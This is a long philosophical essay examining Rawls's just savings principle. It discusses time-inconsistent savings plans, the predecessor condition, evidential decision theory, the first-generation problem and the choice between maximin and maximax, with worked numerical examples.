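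Here is a small version. Society starts with 100 units of capital, and whatever a generation doesn't consume grows by a factor of 1.5 before the next one inherits it. Each generation scores a path by

ln(own consumption) + 0.9 × ln(next generation's consumption).

The logarithm means that each extra unit matters less the more one already has. If each generation consumes 33.3 units, the remaining 66.7 grow back to 100, and this can continue forever. Every generation then scores 6.66.

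A different path does better. Let the first generation consume less so that the second can consume more, on condition that the third starts with 100 again. The two levels of consumption, *c*₁ and *c*₂, then have to satisfy

*c*₁ + *c*₂/1.5 = 33.3 + 33.3/1.5 = 55.6.

The first generation's score is highest when it uses 1/1.9 of this budget itself and leaves 0.9/1.9 for its successor. That gives *c*₁ = 29.2 and *c*₂ = 39.5, and then the cycle repeats. The first generation now scores 6.68 and the second 6.71, so the worst-off generation scores higher than under equality, although it consumes four units less.

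Arrow's theorem predicts this pattern. Suga and Udagawa (2008), in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, restate its conditions. Generations may not give more weight to remoter descendants than to nearer ones, and the return on capital must more than make up for the falling weight. Here the weight falls from 1 to 0.9, while a unit passed on counts for 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so both conditions hold. The theorem implies that consumption rises within each cycle and then drops back, and that the first generation in each cycle is the worst off. The cycle is as long as the number of generations that each one cares about, counting itself, which here is two. If the weight were below about 0.67, passing a unit on would no longer be worthwhile and the cycles would disappear.

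Arrow doubted that a sawtooth matches anyone's intuitive idea of justice. Dasgupta found that later generations have reason to abandon the plan, which is a more serious fault. The second generation inherits 106.1 units and, under the plan, should consume 39.5. But if it applies the same maximin rule to its own situation, it starts a new cycle and consumes only 31.0, hoping that the third generation will get the large share. The third generation then reasons the same way.

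| Generation | Equal consumption | Alternating plan | Everyone plans afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33.3 (score 6.66) | 29.2 (6.68) | 29.2 (6.47) |
| Second | 33.3 (6.66) | 39.5 (6.71) | 31.0 (6.58) |
| Third | 33.3 (6.66) | 29.2 (6.68) | 32.9 (6.69) |
| Fourth | 33.3 (6.66) | 39.5 (6.71) | 35.0 (6.81) |

Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The second generation saves more than the plan calls for, so greed is not the cause. The first generation gave up four units so that its children could have 39.5, but they get 31.0. By its own standard, it would have been better off with equal shares.

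One response is to find a plan that no generation wants to abandon. Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describes Dasgupta's version, in which each generation chooses its best rate of saving while taking its successors' rates as given. With the numbers above, every generation consumes 52.6 percent of what it inherits. That plan is consistent, but capital shrinks from 100 to 71 and then to 50, even though each generation values its children's consumption almost as much as its own.

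Simmons adds that such a plan may be inefficient, and in this example it is. If the first generation saved one more unit and the second consumed all of the proceeds, both would score higher and nobody later would lose. The first generation doesn't save more because it expects its children to pass on nearly half of the extra.

Guillermo Calvo (1978) instead changed what each generation cares about. According to the HET Website, he has each generation care about the next one's overall welfare, which includes that generation's concern for the one after it, and so on without end. He proved that in a standard growth model this can yield a plan that later generations will follow. The plan can also be very demanding. In the example, this kind of concern has the first generation consume 10 units and save 90, when saving 66.7 would have kept capital intact. Consumption then rises by 35 percent a generation.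 Concern for descendants was meant to rescue the family-line assumption, but in this form it brings back the heavy early sacrifices that Rawls disliked in utilitarianism.

Rawls could reply that he measures advantage in primary goods, so a parent's pleasure in a child's prosperity doesn't make up for a smaller share, and a generation with 29.2 units is worse off than one with 33.3. He could also reply that he assumed strict compliance, which would stop the second generation from abandoning the plan. I think the first reply is good. The second is weaker because Rawls wanted people at any time to be able to take up the original position and reach the same principles, and in this model each generation that reasons afresh reaches a different plan. At the least, the models show that "the parties care about their children" is too vague to determine a savings rule. Depending on how we specify that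 care, capital may grow quickly, shrink toward nothing, or go up and down.

### When Rawls gave the assumption up

English and Hubin had each proposed a way to get a savings principle without changing the parties' motives. English brought different generations into the original position, and Hubin extended strict compliance to earlier generations. Rawls had dropped the family-line assumption by *Political Liberalism* (1993), and the *Restatement*, nearly finished by 1989, also omits it. In both books the parties are again mutually disinterested and must choose a savings rule they would want earlier generations to have followed.

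In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses both the family-line assumption and the later test. Although this edition came out in 1999, he made its changes for translations of the book, beginning with the German edition of 1975. It therefore reflects an intermediate stage in his thinking rather than a return to the older view. He had added the later test but had not yet decided that it made the family-line assumption unnecessary.

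## A rule each generation would want its predecessors to have followed

Rawls's later test restricts what the parties may agree to without changing their motives. They may adopt a savings principle only if they would want every earlier generation to have followed it. We can call this restriction the predecessor condition.

Rawls stated the condition twice. In *Political Liberalism*, in a passage Mogensen quotes, the correct principle is the one that people in any generation would adopt for themselves and would want earlier and later generations to follow, "no matter how far back (or forward) in time". The *Restatement* mentions only what the parties want from earlier generations, and adds a procedure. The parties ask how much of their output they would be willing to save at each level of wealth, supposing that all earlier generations had followed the same schedule. Since no generation knows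 its place in the sequence, Rawls concludes that every later one must follow the schedule too. He says the resulting principle "supports legitimate complaints against our predecessors and legitimate expectations about our successors". Under the family-line assumption, it was hard to see how later people could have a complaint of their own, because their only protection was the affection of someone alive before them.

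Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit suggested the idea to Rawls in 1972, a year after *A Theory of Justice* came out. English (1977) reached it independently in *Justice between generations*. She thought Rawls's original assumptions already gave the parties a reason to save. Because he was describing a just society, the parties should assume that other generations save justly too, so choosing a savings principle is not against their interests.

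### Paying and receiving under one schedule

With the condition in place, the argument for saving goes like this:

1. The parties belong to one generation and do not know which.
2. They choose a single savings schedule, which applies to every generation.
3. They may choose only a schedule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
4. They assume strict compliance, so everyone before them has followed the schedule and everyone after them will.
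5. Each party wants as many primary goods as it can get.

A party therefore has to consider both what it would save and what it would inherit under a given schedule. If the rate is very low, it keeps nearly everything it produces but inherits little to produce with, while at a very high rate it inherits a great deal but has to give most of it up. The parties look for a rate they could accept both as savers and as heirs.

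In an invented example, a generation that inherits nothing can produce 40 units. A generation whose predecessor saved *S* units can produce 40 + 10√*S*, so the first few units of capital add a lot and later ones add less. Capital wears out within a generation, so each generation has to replace it. The table compares what successive generations consume under three schedules.

| Schedule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | In the long run |
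|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Save 10 percent of output below 50 units, 20 percent above | 36 | 48 | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| Save half of output | 20 | 42 | 53 | 56 | 58 |

Saving half is worse than the rising schedule for every generation, so a party would reject it whichever generation it belonged to. The party would have to save half of its own output, which outweighs the benefit an heir might see in producing 116 units instead of 80 because its ancestors saved half. Saving nothing is better than the rising schedule only for the first generation, which inherits nothing and saves 4 units under that schedule. Every later generation gains from the rising schedule. Whether the parties can accept the risk of being the first generation is a separate problem.

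Picchio thinks Rawls's condition probably owes something to the economist Edmund Phelps, although Rawls doesn't acknowledge it. In 1961, Phelps asked which constant fraction of output would give every generation the highest consumption if they all saved it. He called the answer the golden rule of accumulation, because each generation saves for the next what it would have wanted the last one to save for it. In the example, a generation in the long run consumes

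40 + 10√*S* − *S*,

which is highest when *S* is 25. Each generation then produces 90 units, saves about 28 percent of them and consumes 65. Beyond that point, an extra unit of capital costs more to replace than it adds to output, so saving more makes every generation poorer.

Phelps and Rawls both ask people to judge a savings rule as givers and as heirs. But Phelps compared only the long-run results and set the same savings rate for rich and poor generations. A first generation that saved 28 percent of its 40 units would have about 29 left, rather than the 36 it would have under the rising schedule. Phelps also sought the highest consumption, whereas Rawls wanted saving to stop once just institutions are secure.

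The predecessor condition does not seem to produce this stopping point. Suppose just institutions in the example need no more than the 16 units of capital that the rising schedule eventually provides. Parties who want more primary goods would still prefer that they and their ancestors save until capital reaches 25, because they would end up with 65 units instead of 64. The gain is tiny here but could be large in an economy with better returns. Mogensen notes that critics have likewise complained that Rawls's later account fails to support the modest schedule he hoped for. The condition can at best show that the parties would save. To show that they would stop where Rawls wanted, he has to add that wealth beyond what just institutions need matters little to them.

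### What strict compliance adds

Rawls's original argument against saving doesn't go away when he adds the condition. Take a party that might belong to a late generation, and suppose its ancestors either followed the rising schedule or saved nothing. It would consume:

| | Ancestors saved | Ancestors did not save |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rising schedule | 64 | 36 |
| Save nothing | 80 | 40 |

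A generation gains 16 units by refusing to save if its ancestors saved, and 4 if they didn't. The parties can't change what their ancestors did, so they seem bound to refuse.

On English's view, strict compliance rules out two of these four outcomes. If every generation follows the chosen principle, no generation can get 80 units by saving nothing after its ancestors saved, or be left with 36 by saving after its ancestors did not. The parties must then choose between 64 units, if every generation saves, and 40, if none does, and they choose to save.

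Brandstedt doubts that strict compliance gives the parties a reason to save, since Rawls had assumed it from the start and the parties still refused. The original position represents a fair agreement among contemporaries, so on Brandstedt's reading, what earlier generations did matters only where it affects how stable the agreement would be. The problem when the parties save nothing therefore can't be that someone has broken the rules.

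Rawls had assumed strict compliance from the start, but in 1971 he didn't apply it to earlier generations. He treated their conduct as a fixed fact that might or might not match the principle the parties were choosing. If everyone in every generation complies, what earlier generations did has to match, so English is right that Rawls hadn't drawn out everything his assumptions implied. But she doesn't explain why a party should assume one thing about its ancestors when it considers saving and another when it considers not saving, even though those ancestors acted long before the party chooses.

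### What the parties are supposed to want

Rawls avoids this question by requiring the parties to choose a rule they would want their predecessors to have followed. He doesn't explain what "want" means here, and Mogensen shows that it is surprisingly hard to explain. Perhaps the parties choose in two steps. They first rule out every schedule they would not want earlier generations to have followed, and then choose the remaining schedule that suits them best.

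Mogensen raises the problem that if the parties keep only the schedule they would *most* like their ancestors to have followed, they will be left with a very demanding one, since heirs do best when their ancestors saved heavily. A more lenient test would leave them saving almost nothing. Suppose they keep every schedule they would prefer their ancestors to have followed over saving nothing. A rule of saving 1 percent then passes. In the second step, the parties again choose self-interestedly, taking the past as fixed, so they pick the lightest schedule still on the list.

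The wording in the *Restatement* fits a different reading, in which the parties compare complete histories without filtering anything. In each history, everyone, including the parties, has followed a given schedule. This comparison favored the rising schedule in the example, and it is probably what Rawls meant. But this reading doesn't explain why someone who cares only about her own share should compare complete histories when most of each one is already over.

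Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, raise another problem with appealing to what the parties want. Saving policies affect who is born, so a person who is glad to be alive might want her ancestors to have saved exactly as they did, because otherwise she would almost certainly not exist. If justice is whatever the parties want their ancestors to have done, then any saving that actually occurred was just, including reckless waste, which is absurd. Rawls might tell the parties to suppose that they would have existed however much their ancestors saved. Mogensen replies that this is false, and that Rawls himself said the parties should not reason from false premises.

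### Is the condition ad hoc?

Rawls gave up the family-line assumption partly because he seemed to have added it only to get the right answer. The predecessor condition is open to the same objection. Brandstedt observes that Rawls's other restrictions on principles, such as the requirement that principles not mention particular people, are general and could belong to any account of what is right. The predecessor condition seems to serve only to make the parties save. Mogensen adds that Rawls uses nothing like it when the parties choose principles for people living at the same time.

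Daniel Attas argues that the condition follows from a requirement Rawls had already set. Rawls ruled out principles that would be self-defeating if everyone acted on them, and principles that are reasonable to follow only while others follow different ones. A free rider's principle fails this test because it benefits the free rider only if others contribute. Brandstedt and Mogensen both answer that saving nothing passes the test. Every generation could save nothing without contradiction. In the example, each would have 40 units and life would go on. A generation that saves nothing also gains by it whether or not its ancestors did the same, so its principle doesn't depend on others following a better one.

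A better defense would state the condition generally, so that whatever the parties are choosing, they must choose principles they would want everyone else to follow. Among contemporaries this adds nothing, because a party that votes for landowners' privileges already has to expect that other people will use them against it. The requirement makes a difference only where some of the people it covers acted before the choice was made, and saving is the obvious case. On this view, Rawls doesn't need a special rule for saving because the general rule covers it.

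This defense also partly gives Brandstedt the independent justification he asks for. He suggests that a society that saves nothing is unfair because its members implicitly want their ancestors to have saved. Accepting the institutions they inherited may be enough to count as wanting this. Most people would recognize this kind of unfairness without a theory of saving, just as they think badly of a driver who expects others to let him in but never lets anyone in himself.

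Brandstedt also objects that Rawls now requires the parties to have a particular desire. Theories of rational choice usually take people's desires as given and cover only how to pursue them consistently, so a party that doesn't care what its ancestors did may be odd but isn't irrational. This objection applies if we treat the condition as part of the parties' psychology. It doesn't apply if the condition restricts which principles they may propose, as the rule against naming particular people does, because the parties can then have any desires.

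Rawls has now replaced concern for descendants with a demand for impartiality between generations, but he has not derived a duty to save from self-interest. Brian Barry saw in this a conflict between Rawls's Kantian test of what rule everyone could follow and his Humean view that justice arises where people of roughly equal power have something to gain from each other. Rawls can answer that he never claimed to derive fairness from self-interest alone. The veil of ignorance also makes selfish parties behave impartially, and he included it because he thought it fair. But the veil works by taking information away, and a party who doesn't know whether she is a tenant can see for herself why she should protect tenants. She can't see in the same way why she should save, and Rawls simply forbids her to choose otherwise.

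*The Role of ‘Previous Generations’ in the Just Savings Principle* (2019) defends the change on more practical grounds. The existence and identity of people who lived before us are more tangible than those of people not yet born, so it may be easier to start from what earlier people did. This is plausible for citizens thinking about a forest or a coastline somebody left them. It helps less in the original position, where the parties know no particular facts about their ancestors.

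### Choosing for the news it brings

Gustafsson and Mogensen try to give the parties a reason of their own to save. They think Rawls's argument against saving goes wrong because he assumes the parties believe that their agreement *causes* certain principles to govern their society. They call this belief the Causal View. A party who holds it will see that her agreement can't cause her grandparents to have done anything.

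They replace it with the Evidential View, on which the parties treat their agreement as evidence of which principles govern their society but don't think they are bringing this about. Since strict compliance covers all of history, the principles they choose are also the ones that earlier generations followed. If the parties choose to save, they learn that their ancestors saved, and if they refuse, they learn that their ancestors left them nothing.

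This gives the parties a reason to save only if it makes sense to choose something because of what that choice is evidence of. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it does, and Newcomb's problem is the standard illustration. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

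Causal decision theorists say you should do whatever can be expected to have the best effects. They would take both boxes, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both leaves you $1,000 better off either way. Evidential decision theorists say you should do what you would be happiest to learn you will do. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box can expect $990,000, and those who take both can expect $11,000.

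The two theories differ in which probabilities they use. Let *k* stand for the possible states of the world that your choice can't affect, and let *u*(*k*, *a*) be how good it is to do *a* if the world is in state *k*. Then:

- the evidential value of *a* is the sum of *P*(*k* given *a*) × *u*(*k*, *a*);
- the causal value of *a* is the sum of *P*(*k*) × *u*(*k*, *a*).

In the savings example, the ancestors either saved or didn't. Under strict compliance, a party that chooses the rising schedule can be certain that they saved, so the evidential value of choosing it is 64. A party that chooses to save nothing can be certain that they didn't, so the value of that choice is 40. The party should therefore choose to save. A causal reasoner starts with some probability *q* that the ancestors saved and keeps it the same whichever option she considers. Following the schedule is worth 36 + 28*q* to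 her and saving nothing is worth 40 + 40*q*, which is higher for every *q*, so she refuses to save.

A party would do better by evidential standards to save as long as it thought the chance that its ancestors had followed the same rule as itself was above about 65 percent.

Rawlsians don't want the parties to rely on precise probabilities, and the parties don't need to. Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that the distinction between evidential and causal reasoning also applies to cautious people who consider many probabilities at once and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the example, if such a person reasons evidentially, every probability she considers gives the same result, so she compares 64 for saving with 40 for not saving, and she saves. If she reasons causally, she compares the lowest expected values, 36 for saving and 40 for not saving, and saves nothing.

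Gustafsson and Mogensen suspect that English had something like this in mind, although she didn't mention evidential decision theory. Their proposal explains why the parties' beliefs about the past should vary with the choice they are considering, which she had left unexplained. It also avoids the puzzles about wanting. The parties weigh the cost of a higher rate against the good news that their ancestors also saved at that rate, instead of filtering schedules, so they have no reason to pick a crushing rate. Each party already knows that she exists, and no news about her ancestors' saving can change her confidence in that. The possibility that she owes her existence to their waste therefore doesn't affect her choice.

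### What the repair costs

Mogensen argues that Rawls needed evidential decision theory from the beginning, even for principles among contemporaries, so it isn't just another ad hoc addition. The parties have to agree unanimously, which raises the question of what would happen if they didn't. The usual answer is that people in identical situations will choose identically, so each can ignore the possibility of disagreement, but a causal reasoner isn't entitled to ignore it.

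Suppose two parties each choose between principles P and Q. If both choose P they get 10 units each, if both choose Q they get 8 each, and if they disagree they get nothing. An evidential reasoner knows that the other party will choose as she does, so she compares 10 with 8 and chooses P. A causal reasoner has to estimate how likely the other party is to choose P, independently of her own choice. If she estimates 30 percent, P has an expected value of 3 units and Q has 5.6, so she chooses Q, even though both parties think it is the worse principle. Mogensen allows that a causal theorist might avoid this result, for example by showing that the parties must treat both choices as equally likely. A Rawlsian could also appeal to Rawls's remark that one person picked at random can stand in for everyone, because a single chooser has nobody to disagree with. But Rawls insisted against the utilitarians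 that justice is an agreement among many people, and he can't rely heavily on the single chooser without abandoning that view.

Mogensen's other argument seems stronger. Rawls's principles mainly concern the positions people are born into. Nobody can cause anything about her own birth, so the parties can't choose fair opportunity for its effect on their own starting point. Someone who holds the Causal View has to imagine them as souls waiting to be born, which Rawls wanted to avoid, or as guardians choosing for other people. The guardians fit badly with Rawls's statement that fair terms are ones the people living under them would agree to. If the parties are ordinary people who have forgotten who they are, they can only *learn* about their starting point by choosing, which is the Evidential View. Rawls's parties were therefore already choosing principles for what they would learn about their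 own positions, and saving is just the case in which this becomes obvious.

However, this repair needs both the Evidential View and evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner who believes that her choice has no effects has no reason to prefer one principle to another. Many philosophers think it is irrational to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and they will also think it is irrational for the parties to save. Rawls tried to build the original position from assumptions that most people could accept, so it is awkward if the duty to save depends on one of the least settled questions about rational choice.

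The repair also depends heavily on strict compliance in the past, which no society has had. Mogensen rejects the supposition that we would have existed however much our ancestors saved, because it is false, but it is equally false that our ancestors followed the just savings principle. He can reply that the parties are working out what a perfectly just society would be like, and that everyone in such a society has complied. But Rawls could then defend his supposition about existence as an idealization too, and it isn't clear why one idealization is acceptable and the other isn't.

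Actual citizens also don't get evidence about the past from their own decisions to save. A government that decides to build a reservoir doesn't thereby learn whether earlier generations saved, and it could look that up anyway. Our reason to save must therefore be that the principle comes from a fair procedure, not that saving gives us good news about our predecessors. The original position works this way in other cases too. An actual landowner knows that he isn't a tenant, so his reason to follow its principles must also be that the procedure is fair. The Evidential View makes the parties' reasoning valid, but the rest of us still need to be convinced that the procedure is fair.

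Finally, Gustafsson and Mogensen remove one of the main reasons for keeping all the parties in one generation. An assembly of everyone who will ever live seemed incoherent because its decisions would change who was in it. If the decisions don't cause anything, they can't change its membership, and the assembly is coherent. Rawls could then put all the generations behind the veil and drop the predecessor condition. He would still have to say how the parties weigh poverty in earlier generations against wealth in later ones, and the averaging rule that Gustafsson and Mogensen favor is a form of the utilitarianism he was trying to replace.

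### A sixth primary good

Brandstedt keeps the parties' motives and their way of choosing, but changes the list of things they want. Rawls eventually listed five primary goods and said that others could be added if necessary. Brandstedt adds "sustainability of values", the assurance that the projects, practices and traditions people value can continue over time. The parties don't know what they will value, but they know that most valuable things lose much of their point if society doesn't last, so each party agrees to save for its own benefit.

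Brandstedt takes the underlying idea from Samuel Scheffler, who asked in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) how people would react if they knew the world would end soon after their own deaths. Scheffler conjectured that they would lose confidence in many of the things they do, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Someone researching a cure for cancer that is decades away would have little reason to go on. Less obviously, taking part in a religion or a national tradition may also depend on there being people to carry it on. Scheffler considered the possibility that nothing would matter to people, but Brandstedt thinks good wine and sunsets would keep their value.

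Brandstedt considers an addition to the list less arbitrary than the predecessor condition because it starts from a view of what people are like. The original position is supposed to model both the choosers and their situation, and a theorist should draw on how citizens of a democracy already understand themselves. Brandstedt suggests that a society that saves nothing treats its members as if they were mayflies. If Rawls's parties save nothing, it may be because he gave them too thin a conception of a person.

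Someone who wants only immediate pleasure may not care what happens after his death. Brandstedt answers that behind the veil such a person doesn't know his own tastes, so he has to protect the values he might have. Rawls defends the other primary goods in the same way, and the defense works here up to a point. But the parties also have to decide how much income to give up for the sixth good, and the more people could do without that good, the less income it is worth. Brandstedt doesn't say how to make this trade, so his proposal doesn't settle the savings rate either.

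He also answers the charge that his proposal is conservative. He argues that the parties protect the general possibility of carrying on what one values, not any particular culture or religion. This makes the proposal more acceptable to liberals, but also weaker. A tradition can survive for centuries under a government that persecutes everybody else, and a scientific project can survive in a country with rigged courts. Parties who save so that valuable things will last need a future society with some wealth and order, but not obviously a just one. They might therefore need less saving than Rawls required, or a different kind.

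The greater difficulty is whom the duty protects. Brandstedt holds that people who refuse to save wrong their contemporaries by undermining projects those contemporaries care about. Like Hubin's account, his sixth good supports only duties *regarding* future people, not duties *to* them, and so seems to identify the wrong people as the victims. Scheffler's conjecture gives the living a better reason to care about the future than Rawls's appeal to family feeling did, and it includes people who have no children. But the predecessor condition at least allowed Rawls to say that people who inherit no working courts or clean water have a complaint of their own against the generation that left them that way.

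## Saving when one's own generation might be the first

The predecessor condition gives the parties a reason to save only if they have predecessors. In the earlier example, the rising schedule left the first generation with 36 units instead of 40, while every later generation gained. A party behind the veil has a reason to refuse because it might belong to that first generation, which saves but receives nothing. The condition can't rule out a refusal by the first generation, because any rule satisfies the condition when there are no predecessors.

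Rawls wrote that every generation gains from a reasonable rate of saving "except possibly the first", and he cited two earlier writers who found this troubling. Kant thought it disconcerting that earlier generations should carry their burdens so that only the last could live in the finished building. Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian writer, saw a kind of chronological unfairness in human development. Rawls called these feelings natural but misplaced. He reasoned that since benefits flow only forward in time and nobody can change that, the way institutions deal with this fact can be just or unjust, but the fact itself cannot.

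That is a fair answer to someone who resents having been born early. But the parties are choosing a rule for institutions, and a rule that makes the first generation save is not a fact of nature. Rawls seems to assume that the parties won't turn out to belong to a poor first generation. Picchio objects that this assumption is as ad hoc as assuming that the parties love their descendants. The family-line assumption at least covered this case, since the first generation would have saved for the second out of affection.

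### Was there a first generation?

In *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), Attas thinks the problem is contrived. Gustafsson and Mogensen quote his remark that the concept of a first generation involves a theological idea of creation and is "more suited to mythology than to philosophy". Human beings evolved gradually, and it is hard to believe that duties of justice began with one generation whose parents had none.

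Picchio replies that the objection requires only a first generation that lives in the circumstances of justice, sets up fair cooperation and consumes less for the sake of its successors, even if other humans came before it. People who founded a just constitution after a civil war might fit this description. They would have inherited roads and farms from the old regime, but they would keep these whether or not they saved, so saving would still reduce their consumption without benefiting them.

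Gustafsson and Mogensen add that a vague boundary doesn't show that there was no first generation. According to epistemicism about vagueness, there is a sharp boundary that we can't discover. According to supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, and wherever we draw this line, some generation is the first past it. They also think a theory of justice should cover a society that has a first generation even if ours had none. Rawls refused to make his principles fit every possible world, but he discussed the first generation himself, so he can hardly dismiss it as too remote.

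Attas's doubts about history would not help the parties much anyway, because the parties know nothing about how their society began and so can't rule out belonging to its first generation.

### Could the parties work out that they are first?

Gustafsson and Mogensen also describe a case in which the parties seem able to discover that they are the first generation. Suppose they may choose a principle on which the first generation saves nothing and has no children. They could reason as follows:

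1. If we choose this principle, no later generation will ever exist.
2. We already exist, so nothing we choose can make it the case that we never did.
3. We therefore can't belong to a later generation, because the existence of later generations depends on our choice.
4. So we are the first generation, and we do best by consuming everything.

Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that the veil doesn't forbid this principle, even if choosing it would reveal who the parties are. The veil, they say, only prevents people from distinguishing themselves from others, and if the parties choose this principle, there won't be any others. Rawls's ban on principles that mention particular people doesn't solve the problem either. As Mogensen points out, the parties could adopt a general rule that every generation is to save nothing and leave no descendants.

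The Evidential View, on which the parties treat their choice only as evidence of which principles their society follows, blocks the argument at the third step, because nobody's existence depends on a choice that has no effects. In a variation that borrows figures from another of Gustafsson and Mogensen's examples, the first generation has 5 units each if it saves nothing, and there is no second generation. If it saves, it has 1 unit each and the second generation has 13. A party that chooses to save learns that there is a second generation, to which it may belong. If the two generations are the same size and the party is equally likely to be in either, it can expect 7 units, more than the 5 it would have if the first generation saved nothing.

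This stops the parties from inferring that they are first, but they could still be first. A party that saves might end up with 1 unit instead of 5, so the parties need a rule for deciding whether to take that chance.

### Why maximin recommends no saving

Rawls illustrates maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, with three options. The first could lose $700 or gain $800 or $1,200, the second could lose $800 or gain $700 or $1,400, and the third could gain $500, $600 or $800. Someone following maximin would choose the third, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500. Someone following maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, would choose the second, because it could gain $1,400. Rawls says maximin would suit someone whose enemy was going to assign him his place in society.

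Picchio compares savings rules in the same way. The numbers below stand for the general level of income and wealth in each generation, and 5 is the level Rawls thought sufficient for just institutions. Picchio calls Rawls's rule the two-stage principle because net saving stops when the accumulation phase ends. Picchio's own rule, the positive savings principle, requires some net saving forever.

| Savings rule | First generation | Second | Third | Any later one |
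|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-stage principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive savings principle | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

The worst outcome is 2 without saving and 1 under either of the other rules, so the maximin choice is not to save, which leaves every generation at 2.

Economists had reached a similar result. According to the HET Website, maximin across generations implies a savings rate of zero when there is no population growth or technical progress, and there are hints of this in Jan Tinbergen (1960) and Robert Solow (1974). The site also notes an exception described by Edmund Phelps and John Riley (1978). If generations overlap, people who save when young may get some of their savings back when they are old, so saving isn't necessarily a pure loss to them.

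Rawls accepted that maximin leads to no saving and declined to apply it to questions of saving. Gustafsson and Mogensen observe that he did not replace it with another rule.

### Rawls's conditions for using maximin

Rawls never recommended maximin for every choice. He discusses a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or *n* and a safer one that pays either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 2, the safer gamble pays 0.5 or 1, and a cautious person might reasonably take it. When *n* is 1,000, it pays 0.001 or 1, and the other pays 0 or 1,000. Maximin still selects the safer gamble, although by then nearly everyone would think this absurd. Rawls thought the rule plausible only where three conditions hold:

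1. The chooser can't reliably estimate how likely the various outcomes are.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought that the choice between his own principles and utilitarianism came close to meeting all three conditions. The parties don't know what position they will occupy, his principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and utilitarianism might justify serfdom. According to Picchio, he tied maximin mainly to the basic liberties in the *Restatement* and said that his own earlier exposition had given the mistaken impression that the difference principle also depends on it. A Rawlsian can therefore keep using maximin to defend the basic liberties without applying it to saving.

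Picchio accepts that the parties have no probabilities to use, but he argues that saving fails the other two conditions. The parties can gain a lot, since later generations reach 5 instead of staying at 2. They also risk little, because Rawls's schedule requires only a low rate of saving from poor generations. Rawls's own reason for keeping the early rates low was what he called the strains of commitment. The parties may agree only to terms they could keep in good faith if things turned out badly for them, and this excludes a harsh rate in a poor society.

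Picchio is right about the gains, and he could have made the point more strongly. Maximin guarantees a level of 2 here, which is too low to secure just institutions. Rawls defended caution in the main choice by saying that his principles guarantee enough. But a party that refuses to save can be sure that no generation will ever have enough.

It is less clear that the possible loss is tolerable. In Picchio's table, whose numbers are only illustrative, the first generation gives up half of what it could have had. If that was very little to begin with, living on half of it may be unbearable. Picchio also measures the general level of wealth, whereas Rawls defined the savings rate from the standpoint of the least advantaged in each generation. When a poor society saves, its poorest members may lose more than the general level suggests.

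The best defense of Picchio here is that the savings schedule can exempt generations too poor to save. Rawls wanted every generation to save something "excluding special circumstances", and destitution is presumably one of them. If a generation that can't save without serious hardship owes nothing, the first to save will be one that can do so without such hardship. Growth then starts later, but a party that turns out to belong to the first saving generation won't face an outcome it could hardly accept.

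### The case for maximax

Picchio thinks the parties should use maximax when choosing a savings rule. He recommends it only when they can't estimate probabilities, could gain significantly more than they could guarantee themselves, and face no outcome they could hardly accept. He argues that saving meets all three conditions. Maximax compares the best possible outcomes, which are 2 without saving and 5 under the two-stage principle, so the parties agree to save even though they might belong to the first generation.

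Under maximax, the parties prefer the positive savings principle to Rawls's rule because the principle's best outcome is higher than 5. The first two generations do equally well under both, but the third loses a unit under the positive savings principle because it has to go on saving. This loss doesn't affect the choice, since maximax compares only the best outcomes. Picchio concludes that the parties would choose endless economic growth, and he acknowledges that Rawls would have rejected this conclusion.

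He tries to make it less demanding than it sounds. A rich society could save so little that its children are only slightly better off. Better technology might also bring growth, which would reduce the need for saving. But returns on capital fall as capital accumulates, so in a society that already has a lot of it, even slow growth from saving alone could become very expensive. Picchio leaves open whether endless growth is possible on a finite planet.

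Growth also has to reach the poor. If the least and most advantaged groups go from 5 and 12 to 5 and 13, the average rises but the poorest gain nothing. Picchio expects a government to deal with this through taxes and the social minimum. He says that if no policy could do so, the difference principle would again imply no saving.

Rejecting maximin is not enough to justify maximax, because there are many rules between the two, such as giving equal weight to the best and worst outcomes. That rule gives no saving a score of 2 and the two-stage principle a score of 3, so it also favors saving, but it takes the first generation's loss into account.

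Rawls can also resist the step from 5 to more than 5. Picchio's argument requires the parties to have a significant amount to gain. They clearly do when saving takes them from 2 to 5, because just institutions become secure, but it isn't obvious that they do beyond 5. Rawls was wary of great wealth, so he could say that the parties have little reason to gamble for it. They might then prefer the two-stage principle, which spares the third generation a sacrifice. Picchio can reply that the parties, as Rawls describes them, always want more primary goods. Rawls holds both views, and he never says how much the parties value wealth beyond what just institutions need.

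Picchio also gives an argument that doesn't depend on maximax. The economist Benjamin Friedman has argued that growth helps liberal democracies flourish and that stagnation goes with declining civility and trust. Picchio allows that this is controversial and that the parties may not be entitled to assume it. But if it is true, even Rawls's own principle may require continued growth, since a society has to save whatever it needs to keep its institutions just.

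### What equal chances would give

The parties would not need maximax if they could assume that they were equally likely to belong to any generation. Picchio doesn't do this calculation, but his table makes it easy. With an equal chance of each of the four columns, a party that refuses to save can expect 2. Under the two-stage principle it can expect

(1 + 3 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.5.

It therefore agrees to save, and it takes full account of the risk of being first.

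Endless growth does less well on this test. If later generations have *Y* units under the positive savings principle, a party with four equal chances expects (8 + *Y*)/4, which is more than 3.5 only if *Y* is above 6. At 5.5, Rawls's rule gives the higher expected amount. With more generations, the later ones' gains above 5 only have to total more than the one unit the third generation gives up.

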